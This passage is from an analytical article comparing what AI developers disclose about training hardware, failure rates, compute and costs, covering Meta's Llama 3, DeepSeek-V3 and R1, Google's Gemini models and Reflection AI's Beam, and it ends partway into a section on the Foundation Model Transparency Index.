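Failure rates are hard to compare between companies without a common definition of failure. *Mycroft* (2025) lists Meta's 419 interruptions alongside a failure every 45 minutes at Microsoft and at least one a day at ByteDance, but these figures mean little without the number of GPUs involved in each case. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) lists 44,184 failures in three months for a ByteDance system on 9,600 GPUs that still achieved 97% effective training time. If they all came from one job on those GPUs, the failure rate per GPU-hour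 would have been about 100 times Meta's. The count probably covers more machines or much less serious faults.

Silent data corruption caused six of the interruptions at Meta, or one every nine days. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites this and Google's expectation of one event every week or two for Gemini as evidence that such faults are now routine. Meta's interval falls within Google's range, but Google didn't disclose how many chips it used, so the rates per chip could be very different.

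Another Meta paper provides the best comparison. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar table for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. That job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, compared with 3.8 calculated from the Llama 3 log. Its effective training time was 95–97%. Faulty GPUs, the top cause in 2024, had fallen to 7.4% of interruptions, partly because Meta isolated malfunctioning machines more quickly. High-bandwidth memory was now the top cause, at 22.9%. Silent corruption and related numerical errors had risen to 5.5%. Meta traced all 37 of these interruptions to seven servers, in investigations that took hours to days.

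For 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues give a rate of one failure every 18 minutes. With restarts of up to 10 minutes, only 44% of the time would be productive if every failure stopped the whole job. Scaling up their rate for 32,000 GPUs in proportion would give a failure only every 50 minutes. They don't explain the difference. Either reliability was worse on the larger cluster or the two figures count different events.

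### Checking the training compute

Meta gives the pretraining compute as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also gives 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and 15.6 trillion tokens:

**6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP**

The match is so close that Meta probably used this formula itself, in which case the agreement confirms only the arithmetic. An independent check needs the hardware. The model card, Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, which covers all three model sizes, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. At 400 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, the result is higher:

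**30.84 million × 3,600 seconds × 400 trillion = 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP**

The hardware figure is 17% higher than Meta's. Time lost to failures and restarts could explain part of the gap, if the GPU-hours include it. At Meta's minimum of 90% effective time, the hardware figure would fall to 4.0 × 10^25, which is still 5% above Meta's.

Another likely cause is attention, which the first formula leaves out. NVIDIA's benchmarking instructions for the same model count 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP per passage, which is 9% more than the formula gives for 8,192 tokens. Meta's speed figures probably include attention, because they fell by only 5% on passages 16 times as long, where attention takes far more of the arithmetic. Adding 9% to the first result gives 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The two methods would then agree if about 93% of the GPU-hours were productive, which is consistent with "higher than 90%".

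That is a neat answer, but other explanations are possible:

- **Extra tokens.** Meta trained on about 800 billion tokens of long passages near the end. The paper describes this stage as following the training on 15.6 trillion tokens, so these may be additional. If so, they would add at least 5% to the compute.
- **A different average speed.** Some of the GPU-hours ran at 430 trillion FLOP/s, some at 380 trillion, and some at speeds Meta didn't publish.
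- **Other work in the GPU-hours.** The card describes them as the total needed to train each model, without saying whether they include fine-tuning. The smaller models give some reason for suspicion. With 15 trillion tokens each, their GPU-hours imply an MFU of only about 25% for the 70B model and 14% for the 8B, before counting attention. Either those runs were much less efficient or the totals include other work.

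Together these could explain more than the whole gap, but Meta's documents don't show how much each contributed. The gap matters little for regulation, because both results are about four times the EU's threshold and they differ by less than the European Commission's 30% margin of error.

The GPU-hours also give a minimum length for the run of 78 days, which is 30.84 million hours divided among 16,384 GPUs. The run probably took longer, because Meta increased the number of GPUs in steps. If a quarter of the GPU-hours had run on 8,192 GPUs, the total would have been 98 days. Meta's engineers described the training as lasting "a period of months" in a 2024 talk at @Scale, an engineering conference.

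Meta called the 54 days of the interruption log a snapshot, but several later works, including Epoch AI's analysis of hardware failures and ByteDance's paper, treat them as the whole run. Even at full scale, 54 days would supply only 21.2 million GPU-hours, about 69% of the total on the model card. Putting 54 days into the hardware formula gives 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, too little to process the 15.6 trillion tokens.

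### What Meta left out

Meta places the cluster in one building but doesn't name the site. The emissions figures don't help to locate it. The model card gives 8,930 tons of CO2-equivalent for the 405B model before any credit for renewable energy purchases. At 700 watts per GPU, the run would use 21.6 gigawatt-hours, which implies 0.41 kg per kilowatt-hour. Meta used the US average of 0.385 kg for the first LLaMA, and adding a small allowance for cooling gives about the same result, so it may have used an average again. The 21.6 gigawatt-hour estimate also leaves out the power used by the rest of the server, so actual consumption was probably higher.

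Neither document gives a cost. At the rental prices Denain and Wu assume, the 405B model's GPU-hours would cost $46 million to $93 million. Meta's spending on its own hardware could be quite different.

The paper also omits the total resources used in development. Meta disclosed that it chose the model's size with the help of small experiments, with compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, but not how many it ran or their total compute. It reported no failed or abandoned large runs, and described the main run as very stable, with no need to intervene when the model's error rose. Unlike the first LLaMA paper, this one does not estimate the energy used in development. It also gives no separate compute figure for post-training, which took six rounds and required the model to generate many candidate answers per prompt.

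The paper does not give the run's start or end date, or the number of GPUs in use at each point. If Meta never used more than 16,384 GPUs at once, the run took at least 78 days, so it began no later than early May 2024.

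## The DeepSeek-V3 report of December 2024

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released the open-weight model V3 in December 2024. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the number and type of GPUs and the GPU-hours for each stage of training. Unlike Meta, DeepSeek also gave a cost for the run, $5.576 million, which was publicly disputed a month later. The report gives no utilization figure, but readers can calculate one.

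### The cluster and its links

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, in 256 servers of eight. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export controls. Nvidia cut the speed of the NVLink connections inside each server from 900 gigabytes per second to 400, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), the company's follow-up paper on hardware.

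The figure of 400 gigabytes per second for NVLink combines both directions. NVLink carries 200 gigabytes per second each way, of which DeepSeek could use about 160. For traffic between servers, each GPU has its own InfiniBand card, which is rated at 50 gigabytes per second and carries about 40 in practice. Links inside a server are therefore about four times as fast as links between servers. The V3 report gives the ratio as 3.2 because it divides NVLink's practical speed by InfiniBand's rated speed.

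The network between servers has two layers of switches, compared with three in Meta's Llama 3 cluster, and could in theory connect 16,384 GPUs. Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek deployed "just over two thousand" because of policy and regulatory constraints.

### How DeepSeek worked around the slow links

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, and it uses 37 billion of them for each token. Most of its layers contain 256 specialized sub-networks, called experts. Each of these layers sends a token to eight of the 256, plus one additional expert that every token uses. DeepSeek spread the 256 experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers, so almost every token had to travel to other GPUs and back in each of these layers. Without countermeasures, this communication would have taken about as long as the computation.

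Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* estimates that if all tokens traveled over InfiniBand as 16-bit numbers, sending them to their experts in the forward pass alone would take more than 11 days over all of pretraining. Returning the results and doing the same for the backward pass would multiply that time, possibly to more than the run's total length.

DeepSeek first reduced the traffic by limiting each token to experts in at most four servers. A token crosses InfiniBand once for each server, and NVLink then passes it to the right GPUs within that server. DeepSeek also halved the data sent to the experts by using FP8, though it kept BF16 for the results coming back. Together these two measures would cut Epoch AI's figure of 11 days to under three.

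DeepSeek then overlapped most of the remaining communication with computation. A scheduling method called DualPipe pairs one batch of tokens in its forward pass with another in its backward pass on the same GPU, so the GPU can compute on one while the other waits for data. DualPipe also feeds batches into the pipeline from both ends, which reduces GPU idle time at the start and end of each step. However, it requires keeping two copies of the model's parameters.

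DeepSeek also reserved 20 of the H800's 132 processor cores (15%), called streaming multiprocessors, for moving data. These cores forward tokens between InfiniBand and NVLink, add up results and convert number formats, while their circuits for fast matrix arithmetic sit unused. DeepSeek asked chipmakers to move the communication work to a separate processor.

Slow NVLink also ruled out tensor parallelism, which Meta used inside each Llama 3 server. Without tensor parallelism, each GPU must hold more of the model, so DeepSeek saved memory by storing some intermediate results in FP8 and recomputing others.

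The main purpose of FP8, however, was to speed up matrix multiplication, which in theory runs twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16. Because FP8 is less precise, DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scaling factor, so that one extreme value would distort only its own block. H800s also keep only about 14 bits of precision when adding up FP8 products, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one test, so DeepSeek moved the running totals to more precise circuits after every 128 products. DeepSeek kept some sensitive parts of the model, including attention, at higher precision. On two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss with FP8 stayed within 0.25% of the loss with BF16.

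How much of this came from the export controls is debatable. Zhao and colleagues present several of the choices as responses to the H800's limits. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay, Amodei denies that the controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations. He runs Anthropic, a competitor, and was arguing for stricter controls. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism directly because of the H800's slower NVLink. The other choices would probably have helped on H100s too, because InfiniBand is the tighter limit for a model with experts spread across eight servers, and the H800's InfiniBand connection is as fast as the 400-gigabit links in Meta's H100 cluster.

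### GPU-hours and the $5.576 million

The table gives DeepSeek's GPU-hours and costs by stage. The times are calculated by dividing the hours among all 2,048 GPUs.

| Stage | H800-hours | Time on the full cluster | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | 54.2 days | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer passages | 119,000 | 2.4 days | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | 2.4 hours | $0.010 million |
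| Total | 2,788,000 | 56.7 days | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek reports 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, and 14.8 trillion tokens at that rate take exactly the 2,664,000 GPU-hours it reports for pretraining. This suggests the company calculated the total from a steady speed, as Meta apparently did for the first LLaMA. If so, the total leaves out time lost to hardware failures. Zhao and colleagues give 19.9 seconds per training step, which works out to within about 0.1% of DeepSeek's reported rate.

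DeepSeek says only that it never had to return to an earlier checkpoint because of a jump in the model's error, and it published no count of hardware failures. At the rate Meta recorded for Llama 3, a run of this size would have had about 53 interruptions, or one a day. Pretraining took "less than two months". If that means calendar time, failures can't have delayed it by more than about six days.

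The second stage trained V3 to handle passages of up to 128,000 tokens. It used about 126 billion tokens, under 1% of the pretraining total, but took over five times more GPU-hours per token than pretraining. Most of the increase comes from attention over the longer passages, which raises the arithmetic per token to about 3.3 times the pretraining level, based on the dimensions in the report. The GPUs must also have run less efficiently.

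The post-training figure of 5,000 GPU-hours looks very small, and it probably leaves out some of the compute involved. DeepSeek improved V3's reasoning in this stage by training it on output from a model in its R1 series. The figure is unlikely to include the training of that model, since DeepSeek later reported 147,000 GPU-hours for R1 itself.

The price of $2 per GPU-hour is an assumption. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* quotes the report as saying the run took place on "our own cluster", so DeepSeek was not paying rent by the hour. At the rental prices Denain and Wu assume, the same GPU-hours would cost $4.2 million to $8.4 million. Buying a cluster costs far more. Zhao and colleagues estimate that this type of network alone costs about $4,390 per GPU, or $9 million for 2,048 GPUs, which is more than the stated cost of the whole run.

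### The missing utilization figure

The published numbers are enough to calculate utilization. The parameter and token counts give the training compute:

**6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP**

This is about a third of the EU's threshold. Dividing it by the pretraining time gives the speed of each GPU:

**3.3 × 10^24 FLOP ÷ (2.664 million × 3,600 seconds) = about 343 trillion FLOP/s**

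The H800's BF16 peak is 989 trillion FLOP/s, so the MFU is 35%. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues published two higher figures, 38.9% and 43.7%, from a comparison of network designs on 2,048 GPUs. Their figures are higher because they counted more operations per token. Throughput was almost the same, at 272.8 billion tokens per day in their measurements and 273.1 billion implied by the V3 report's figures.

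| Operations counted | FLOP per token | Speed per GPU (trillion FLOP/s) | Share of BF16 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters only | 222 billion | 343 | 35% |
| Parameters and attention to earlier tokens | About 250 billion | 385 | 38.9% |
| Parameters and attention to all tokens | About 280 billion | 432 | 43.7% |

V3's unusually large attention layers add about 31 billion FLOP per token, or 14%, to the usual formula's result on passages of 4,096 tokens. A language model compares each token only with earlier ones, so nearly half of all possible comparisons are unnecessary. Some software counts them anyway, which adds roughly another 31 billion FLOP per token and gives the highest figure.

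The middle figure best fits the definition of MFU, which counts the operations the model requires. It is also the one to compare with the 41% Meta reported for Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, since Meta's figure probably includes attention as well. DeepSeek came close to Meta's utilization with a design that needs much more communication. However, the comparison favors V3 because most of its matrix multiplication was in FP8, which the chip runs faster.

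The FP8 peak is about twice as high, so 343 trillion FLOP/s is 17% of it. Epoch AI calculated 23% in early 2025 because it assumed DeepSeek had the PCIe version of the H800, which has a lower FP8 peak of about 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Zhao and colleagues identify the chips as the faster SXM version. (Denain and Wu use the SXM version's peak for BF16 and the PCIe version's for FP8.) V3 used both number formats, so neither the BF16 peak nor the FP8 peak is entirely right for it.

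### The dispute of early 2025

The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report states right after the total that the cost excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, developers remove or change one part of a model to see what difference it makes.

Readers can estimate the compute used by one of the excluded experiments. To test FP8, DeepSeek trained a model similar to V3's predecessor, V2, which uses 21 billion parameters per token, on about a trillion tokens, once in FP8 and once in BF16. Together, the two runs would take about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly 8% of V3's pretraining compute.

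Early reactions mostly concerned the training run itself. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that it was now possible to train a frontier-class model for less than $6 million. He quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who noted that Llama 3 405B had taken 11 times as many GPU-hours. Nearly all of that difference comes from the models' design, because Llama 3 uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses. The two companies trained on similar numbers of tokens and got similar speeds from each GPU.

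The published figure for V3's training cost reached a much larger audience after January 20, 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 that works through problems step by step before answering. Investors sold technology stocks, and Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value in one day. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI costs far exceed $5.5 million claim* and Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* both attributed the V3 figure to R1. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Bank of America called the number "misleading" because it left out research and experiments, although DeepSeek had disclosed that omission itself. Some outlets mentioned the omission, including the German site heise online in *DeepSeek*.

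Gregory Allen told a US congressional committee that many people had taken V3's efficiency as evidence that export controls had failed and that advanced AI doesn't need huge numbers of chips. He saw some merit in the first claim but rejected the second.

The main challenge to DeepSeek's account came from *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The firm believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs, which it shared with High-Flyer. SemiAnalysis counted about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. The rest were presumably H20s, a later chip for the Chinese market, and the firm said DeepSeek had many more of these on order. It estimated total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate them.

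This is consistent with the V3 report, since a company with 50,000 GPUs could train a model on 2,048 of them, or 4%. Meta's largest Llama 3 run used a similar share of the H100s the company planned to own. Patel and colleagues themselves compared the $6 million to the price of one part on a product's bill of materials. TechSpot nevertheless presented the $1.6 billion as the true cost and contrasted it with DeepSeek's claim, although the two numbers measure different things.

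The evidence for the 50,000 figure is thin. Amodei repeated it as a reported number and said "we can't be certain" it is true. He pointed out that the US had allowed H800 sales until October 2023 but had never allowed H100 sales, so any H100s must have been smuggled. Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek had complied with the controls. DeepSeek has disclosed slightly more than 2,048 H800s. In a company post that Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces, it reported using up to 278 servers, or 2,224 GPUs, to answer users' requests in late February 2025. That number fits the "just over two thousand" in the 2025 hardware paper, so these may be the same machines, but neither document says how many GPUs the company has in total.

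The reported GPU-hours are fairly credible. Anyone can download V3 and confirm its size, and Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had underreported the cost. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts about 2.5 million GPU-hours from general formulas. Applying Denain and Wu's assumed utilization of 15–35% to V3's training compute gives 2.6 to 6.2 million for pretraining, so DeepSeek's figure is at the efficient end of a plausible range, which FP8 could explain.

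The token count is harder to verify, as Amodei noted, because it leaves no clear trace in the finished model. But even if DeepSeek had secretly trained on twice as many tokens, the run would have cost about $11 million at $2 per GPU-hour, still far below $1.6 billion.

The cost of developing V3 lies between the two numbers. If its final training run accounted for the same share of research and development compute spending that Denain and Wu found at three other companies, developing V3 would have cost about $25 million to $58 million in compute alone. This is a rough guess, since DeepSeek was working on several models at once and has not published its research spending.

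### R1's training cost

DeepSeek's first paper on R1 did not mention compute. Patel and colleagues argued that DeepSeek deliberately left out the figure because it would have shown that the company had more GPUs than it acknowledged. Epoch AI roughly estimated that training R1 cost about $1 million on top of the cost of V3.

DeepSeek published R1's training cost in September 2025, in the supplementary material to the peer-reviewed *Nature* paper by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The updated preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), breaks the cost down by stage, again at $2 per GPU-hour. All the reinforcement learning ran on 512 H800s.

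| Stage | H800-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, a first version trained by reinforcement learning alone | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating examples for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The GPU hours for R1-Zero match the stated 198 hours on 512 GPUs. For R1, the paper gives the duration as "about 4 days, or roughly 80 hours". The table uses 80 hours. Four full days would be 96 hours and add about $16,000.

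Epoch AI's estimate was more than three times too high, which is reasonable given how little information it had, but it may have come that close by luck. Epoch AI assumed that the model generated 65,536 answers per training step, whereas the updated preprint gives 512 for a smaller model that DeepSeek trained in a similar way. If R1-Zero also used 512, Epoch AI overestimated the amount of arithmetic more than a hundredfold. It also assumed that the GPUs would run as efficiently as in pretraining, but 512 answers per step would imply an MFU of only about 1%, so the two errors would have largely canceled out.

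The published figure undercuts the argument that DeepSeek had kept quiet to hide a large fleet, because 512 GPUs is a quarter of the cluster it had already disclosed. But the new figure, like the old one, is incomplete. It leaves out preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek ran on older A100s, and covers only what was added to V3. Including V3's own training, the total is $5.87 million.

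Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* and The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* both reported that the $294,000 did not include V3's cost. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China’s Astonishing DeepSeek Model* reported that training the model took $294,000 and 512 chips.

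## What model documents of 2025 and 2026 say about hardware

Developers now differ widely in what they publish about training hardware. In July 2025 Google named the chips used to train its closed Gemini 2.5 models and described its fault handling in detail, but did not say how many chips it used. Its main model cards for the Gemini 3 series contain only a general description of TPUs. Reflection AI, which released Beam with open weights in November 2026, published nearly every figure needed to check the model's pretraining. Google's documents don't show what other leading closed developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, disclose.

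### Gemini 2.5

Google's *Gemini 2.5* report (2025) covers Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash and the earlier 2.0 Flash models. Google trained them on "multiple 8960-chip pods" of TPUv5p chips, a newer generation than the TPUv4s it used for Gemini Ultra. The pods were in more than one data center. As with Ultra, Google split the training data among the pods, and all of them completed each step together.

"Multiple" means at least two pods, or 17,920 chips, which is more than twice the minimum for Ultra. Google again gives no maximum. A TPUv5p has a BF16 peak of 459 trillion FLOP/s, so at an assumed MFU of 40%, two pods would take about 35 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and ten pods would take about a week. Google's section on training infrastructure gives neither the MFU nor the length of the run, so readers can't calculate a minimum for training compute even from the minimum chip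 count.

Google disclosed that the Gemini 2.5 models use a mixture-of-experts design, but its descriptions of the architecture and training data include no parameter or token counts. Readers therefore can't estimate training compute by counting operations either.

Those counts would not be enough to estimate training compute for the smaller models, because Google trained them by distillation, in which a small model learns to match the predictions of a larger teacher model. The usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token covers only the small model. The teacher's forward passes add 2 FLOP per token for each of its active parameters, so a teacher with three times as many active parameters as the small model would double the total, unless Google reused the same predictions for several models. Google kept only part of the teacher's prediction for each token to save storage, but this did not reduce the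 teacher's computation.

Google also increased the compute it used for reinforcement learning, by an amount it did not give in its account of post-training.

### What the Gemini 2.5 failure figures imply

Google disclosed more about failures. In earlier runs, a hardware fault could stop training for 10 minutes or more while the system waited for healthy machines. During the Gemini 2.5 run, hardware failures interrupted training several times an hour. Even two 10-minute delays an hour would have wasted a third of the time.

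Google divided the chips into groups called slices. When a slice failed, the system rearranged the work among the rest so that training could continue. Each interruption delayed training by tens of seconds, and the run continued at about 97% of its normal speed while the slice recovered.

Overall, the chips spent 93.4% of the time computing. Google attributes about half of the remaining 6.6% to these rearrangements, or about two minutes an hour. If each took between 20 and 60 seconds, there were two to six an hour, which fits Google's description.

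The failure figures are also weak evidence of the cluster's size. If the missing slice accounts for the whole loss of speed, a drop to 97% implies about 33 slices. Google did not give the size of a slice. If the cluster had two pods, each slice would have about 540 chips, but if every slice were a full pod, the cluster would have nearly 300,000 chips.

The failure rate suggests more than two pods. Meta's Llama 3 run had a confirmed or suspected hardware problem about once every 65,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster would need about 130,000 chips to have two failures an hour. Two failures an hour on two pods (17,920 chips) would mean one every 9,000 chip-hours, about seven times Meta's rate. That is possible, since TPUs may fail more often than GPUs and the two companies may count failures differently.

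Google did not give a goodput figure for Gemini 2.5, but its other figures suggest that about 89% of elapsed time went to useful steps. The run spent 93.4% of its time computing, and about 4.5% of the computed steps were either repeats or steps that Google discarded while debugging the model. Google had reported 97% goodput for its largest Gemini 1.0 job. The newer run may have lost more time because it was larger, or the older figure may leave out some kinds of debugging.

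Google also changed how it handles silent data corruption. On earlier large runs, engineers could take many hours to find the faulty machine, and then had to repeat many possibly corrupt steps. For Gemini 2.5, the system immediately repeated any step with suspicious results, then compared checksums from each chip to find the source of any error. Google usually identified faulty chips within a few minutes.

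Google's system repeated about 0.25% of steps because of suspected hardware corruption, and 6% of those repeats confirmed it, or about one step in 6,700 overall. If a step took 20 seconds, as in DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, Google would have found a corrupt step every day and a half, compared with one interruption from silent corruption every nine days for Llama 3. But Google did not give the length of a step in this account, and one faulty chip may have corrupted several steps before Google removed it.

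### The Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 documents

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that "Gemini 3 Pro was trained using Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs)." The rest of the hardware entry explains in general terms that TPUs are fast, often have a lot of memory and can work together in pods. The card doesn't give the TPU generation, number of chips, training duration or training compute.

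Google DeepMind's model card puts its hardware entry under the heading "Implementation and Sustainability" but gives no figure for energy, carbon or water. On sustainability, the company states only that the efficiency of TPUs is in line with Google's commitment to operate sustainably. It introduces the card as more informative than earlier ones and hopes the extra detail will help on training data, distribution and intended uses.

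Some of the contrast between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 comes from comparing a technical report with a model card, so it doesn't prove that Google became more secretive after Gemini 2.5. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash*, the card for one of the models in the July 2025 report, has the same general wording and describes the hardware simply as TPUs. The card omits the TPUv5p and the 8,960-chip pods that the report describes.

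The Gemini 3 Pro card also leaves open whether Google used other chips alongside its TPUs. When a journalist asked, Google confirmed that the model "was fully trained on our custom TPUs" (Marin, 2025, *Google challenges Nvidia*). Marin considered this significant because many people had long regarded Nvidia's GPUs as indispensable. The confirmation helps very little in estimating compute, since peak speed depends on the TPU generation.

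Later cards in the series contain even less. The hardware entry in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) refers readers to the card for the previous version, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026). That card refers them to *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, which leads to *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* and then to *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*. Readers have to open five documents to reach the same general paragraph about TPUs. The chain for the larger model is shorter, with *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* referring back to the card for Gemini 3 Pro.

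The chain of references also leaves some of the training undescribed. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, dates the Gemini 3 Flash card to December 17, 2025. Gemini 3.8 Flash has a knowledge cutoff of March 2026, although its knowledge of some subjects may stop at January 2025. So Google must have trained the model on newer data after publishing the paragraph at the end of the chain. That paragraph can't describe the later training, and the 3.8 Flash card doesn't give the length, hardware or compute of that training.

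The Google DeepMind index lists 16 Gemini cards dated 2026, including cards for image and audio models. Referring back to earlier documents saves work at that pace, but Google could still have stated the additional compute in one line per card.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind published a much longer safety document, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*. Its section headings through page 92 cover topics such as safeguards, biological and cyber risks, manipulation and loss of control. None refers to training hardware or compute. The section headed "Model Training" is about a page long and belongs to the chapter on safety and security mitigations.

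### Beam's utilization and failures

In steady state, each GPU training Beam sustained about 473 trillion FLOP/s, compared with 400 trillion for Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs and 343 trillion for DeepSeek-V3. Beam's MFU was still only 21%, compared with the 41% Meta reported for Llama 3, because Reflection AI divides by the newer chip's peak speed, which is 2.3 times the H100's.

Communication is one likely reason. Beam uses less than 5% of its parameters for each token, so its GPUs do little arithmetic for the amount of data they exchange. Reflection AI kept the exchanges that occur within a layer on the fast NVLink connections inside each rack. These connect 72 GPUs, compared with eight in one of Meta's servers. Between racks, each GPU had a 400-gigabit connection, the same speed as in Meta's H100 cluster, although Reflection AI's GPUs were much faster.

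Reflection AI also reports that a routine for rescaling intermediate results occupied so many of the GPU's cores that it delayed communication. Replacing the routine with a faster version shortened each training step by 10% and left enough cores free that Reflection AI, unlike DeepSeek, did not have to reserve any for communication.

Failures took up much of Beam's pretraining run. Excluding the 1.7 days when the cluster did other work, the run had a restart every 4.7 hours, or about one per 29,000 GPU-hours. Llama 3 had an unexpected interruption about every 50,000 GPU-hours, and Lablup recorded a failure every 39,000 GPU-hours on its B200s. The definitions differ, but a higher rate would be expected from newer hardware.

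Reflection AI lists a wide range of causes for interruptions across its training runs. Several power failures made the entire fleet unusable. Login credentials expired in the middle of a run and crashed the job. Faulty network cards left jobs hanging until a separate timer shut them down, because a bug in Nvidia's communication software kept the error from being reported.

A typical restart took about an hour in all. Before the first new training step, the system took a median of 5.5 minutes to detect the failure, shut down and find machines, and a median of 4.2 minutes to start up again. Reaching 95% of normal efficiency took a median of 50 minutes. In 19 cases the job crashed again before it had fully recovered.

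Reflection AI relaunched the job before the last fifth of the training steps with all the fixes it had accumulated. It had adjusted its alerts, changed how often it saved checkpoints and improved its detection of faulty hardware. Goodput rose from 73.2% before the relaunch to 92.3% over the final 3.4 days, bringing the figure for the whole run to 77.0%.

These details allow another check on the published MFU. If every step processed the same number of tokens, the last fifth covered 4.76 trillion of Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens. Processing them in 3.4 days at 92.3% goodput requires about 401 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, or an MFU of 17.8%. Reflection AI reports an average of 18% for the whole run.

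### Beam's later training stages

Reflection AI discloses less about the stages after pretraining. The first part of midtraining lasted 69.0 hours with goodput of 81.3%, and the second lasted 24.8 hours with goodput of 86.1%. The company's table of GPU deployments covers only pretraining and reinforcement learning. If midtraining used the same 6,144 GPUs as pretraining, it added about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 14% of the pretraining total, before counting attention.

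The amount of compute used for reinforcement learning is more uncertain, because Reflection AI's table of MFU figures stops at midtraining. The company generated more than 100 million attempts at tasks in about 7 million GPU-hours, so each attempt took at most about four minutes of GPU time, including the training that followed. Over those GPU-hours, each percentage point of average utilization amounts to 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP. At 1%, reinforcement learning would have used about a sixth as much compute as pretraining, and at 6%, slightly more than pretraining.

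An average would be hard to define because the work kept changing. For every GPU that updated the model, between 3.9 and 5.4 others generated attempts, and Reflection AI used five configurations of different sizes for the training part during the campaign. Training on long passages also required full recomputation, which pretraining did not.

When a GPU that was generating attempts failed, the system could often replace it without stopping training. The system automatically resolved 89 of the 99 recorded failures. One large fault took down several racks and caused the loss of about 7% of a batch of attempts, which the company considered acceptable.

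GPU counts also leave out some of the machines used in training. Beam learned partly by writing and running code, and each task needed its own disposable environment. Reflection AI ran these environments in more than 20 clusters across two cloud companies and four regions. Neither formula for training compute includes the computation done in them.

### Open weights and open cluster data

The table compares disclosures about Beam's pretraining with those in three Google documents. A dash marks an item missing from the document's description of the model, its training data or its hardware.

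| Item | Gemini 2.5 report (July 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro card (November 2025) | Gemini 3.8 Flash card (September 2026) | Beam report (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Closed | Closed | Closed | Open |
| Accelerator | TPUv5p | TPU, generation not given | Refers to an earlier card | Nvidia GB300 |
| Number of accelerators | "Multiple" pods of 8,960 | – | – | 6,144 |
| Interconnect | – | – | – | NVLink within racks; 400 gigabits/s per GPU between racks |
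| MFU | – | – | – | 21% steady; 18% average |
| Duration | – | – | – | 21.9 days |
| Lost time | 6.6% of time not computing; 4.5% of steps repeated or discarded | – | – | 23.0% of elapsed time |
| Active parameters | – | – | – | 23.4 billion |
| Training tokens | – | – | – | 23.8 trillion |
| Training compute | – | – | – | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (calculated from parameters and tokens) |
| Energy | – | – | – | – |

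None of the three Google documents gives a total chip count. The Gemini 2.5 report comes closest, lacking only the number of pods needed to calculate the total.

Beam's developer, like those of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, released the weights together with detailed hardware figures. Anyone can count the parameters of a model with open weights, but readers depend on the developer for the number of chips, GPU-hours and training tokens. DeepSeek, for example, did not publish R1's GPU-hours until eight months after releasing the model.

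Closed weights don't rule out disclosure either. OpenAI published GPT-3's training compute, and Google published PaLM's chip count, without releasing either model's weights. Google could likewise publish the pod count, MFU and length of the Gemini 2.5 run.

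## How far disclosure has fallen, and why

Two projects have tried to measure disclosure across many companies. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, has scored major developers since 2023. Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts most open-weight models, audited hardware information for nearly 4,000 models in 2026. The index's average score has fallen sharply since 2024, mostly because it now covers a different set of companies. The evidence that companies disclose less is stronger for compute.

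### The Transparency Index

The index awards one point for each of 100 yes-or-no questions about a company's flagship model. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40.7 in December 2025.

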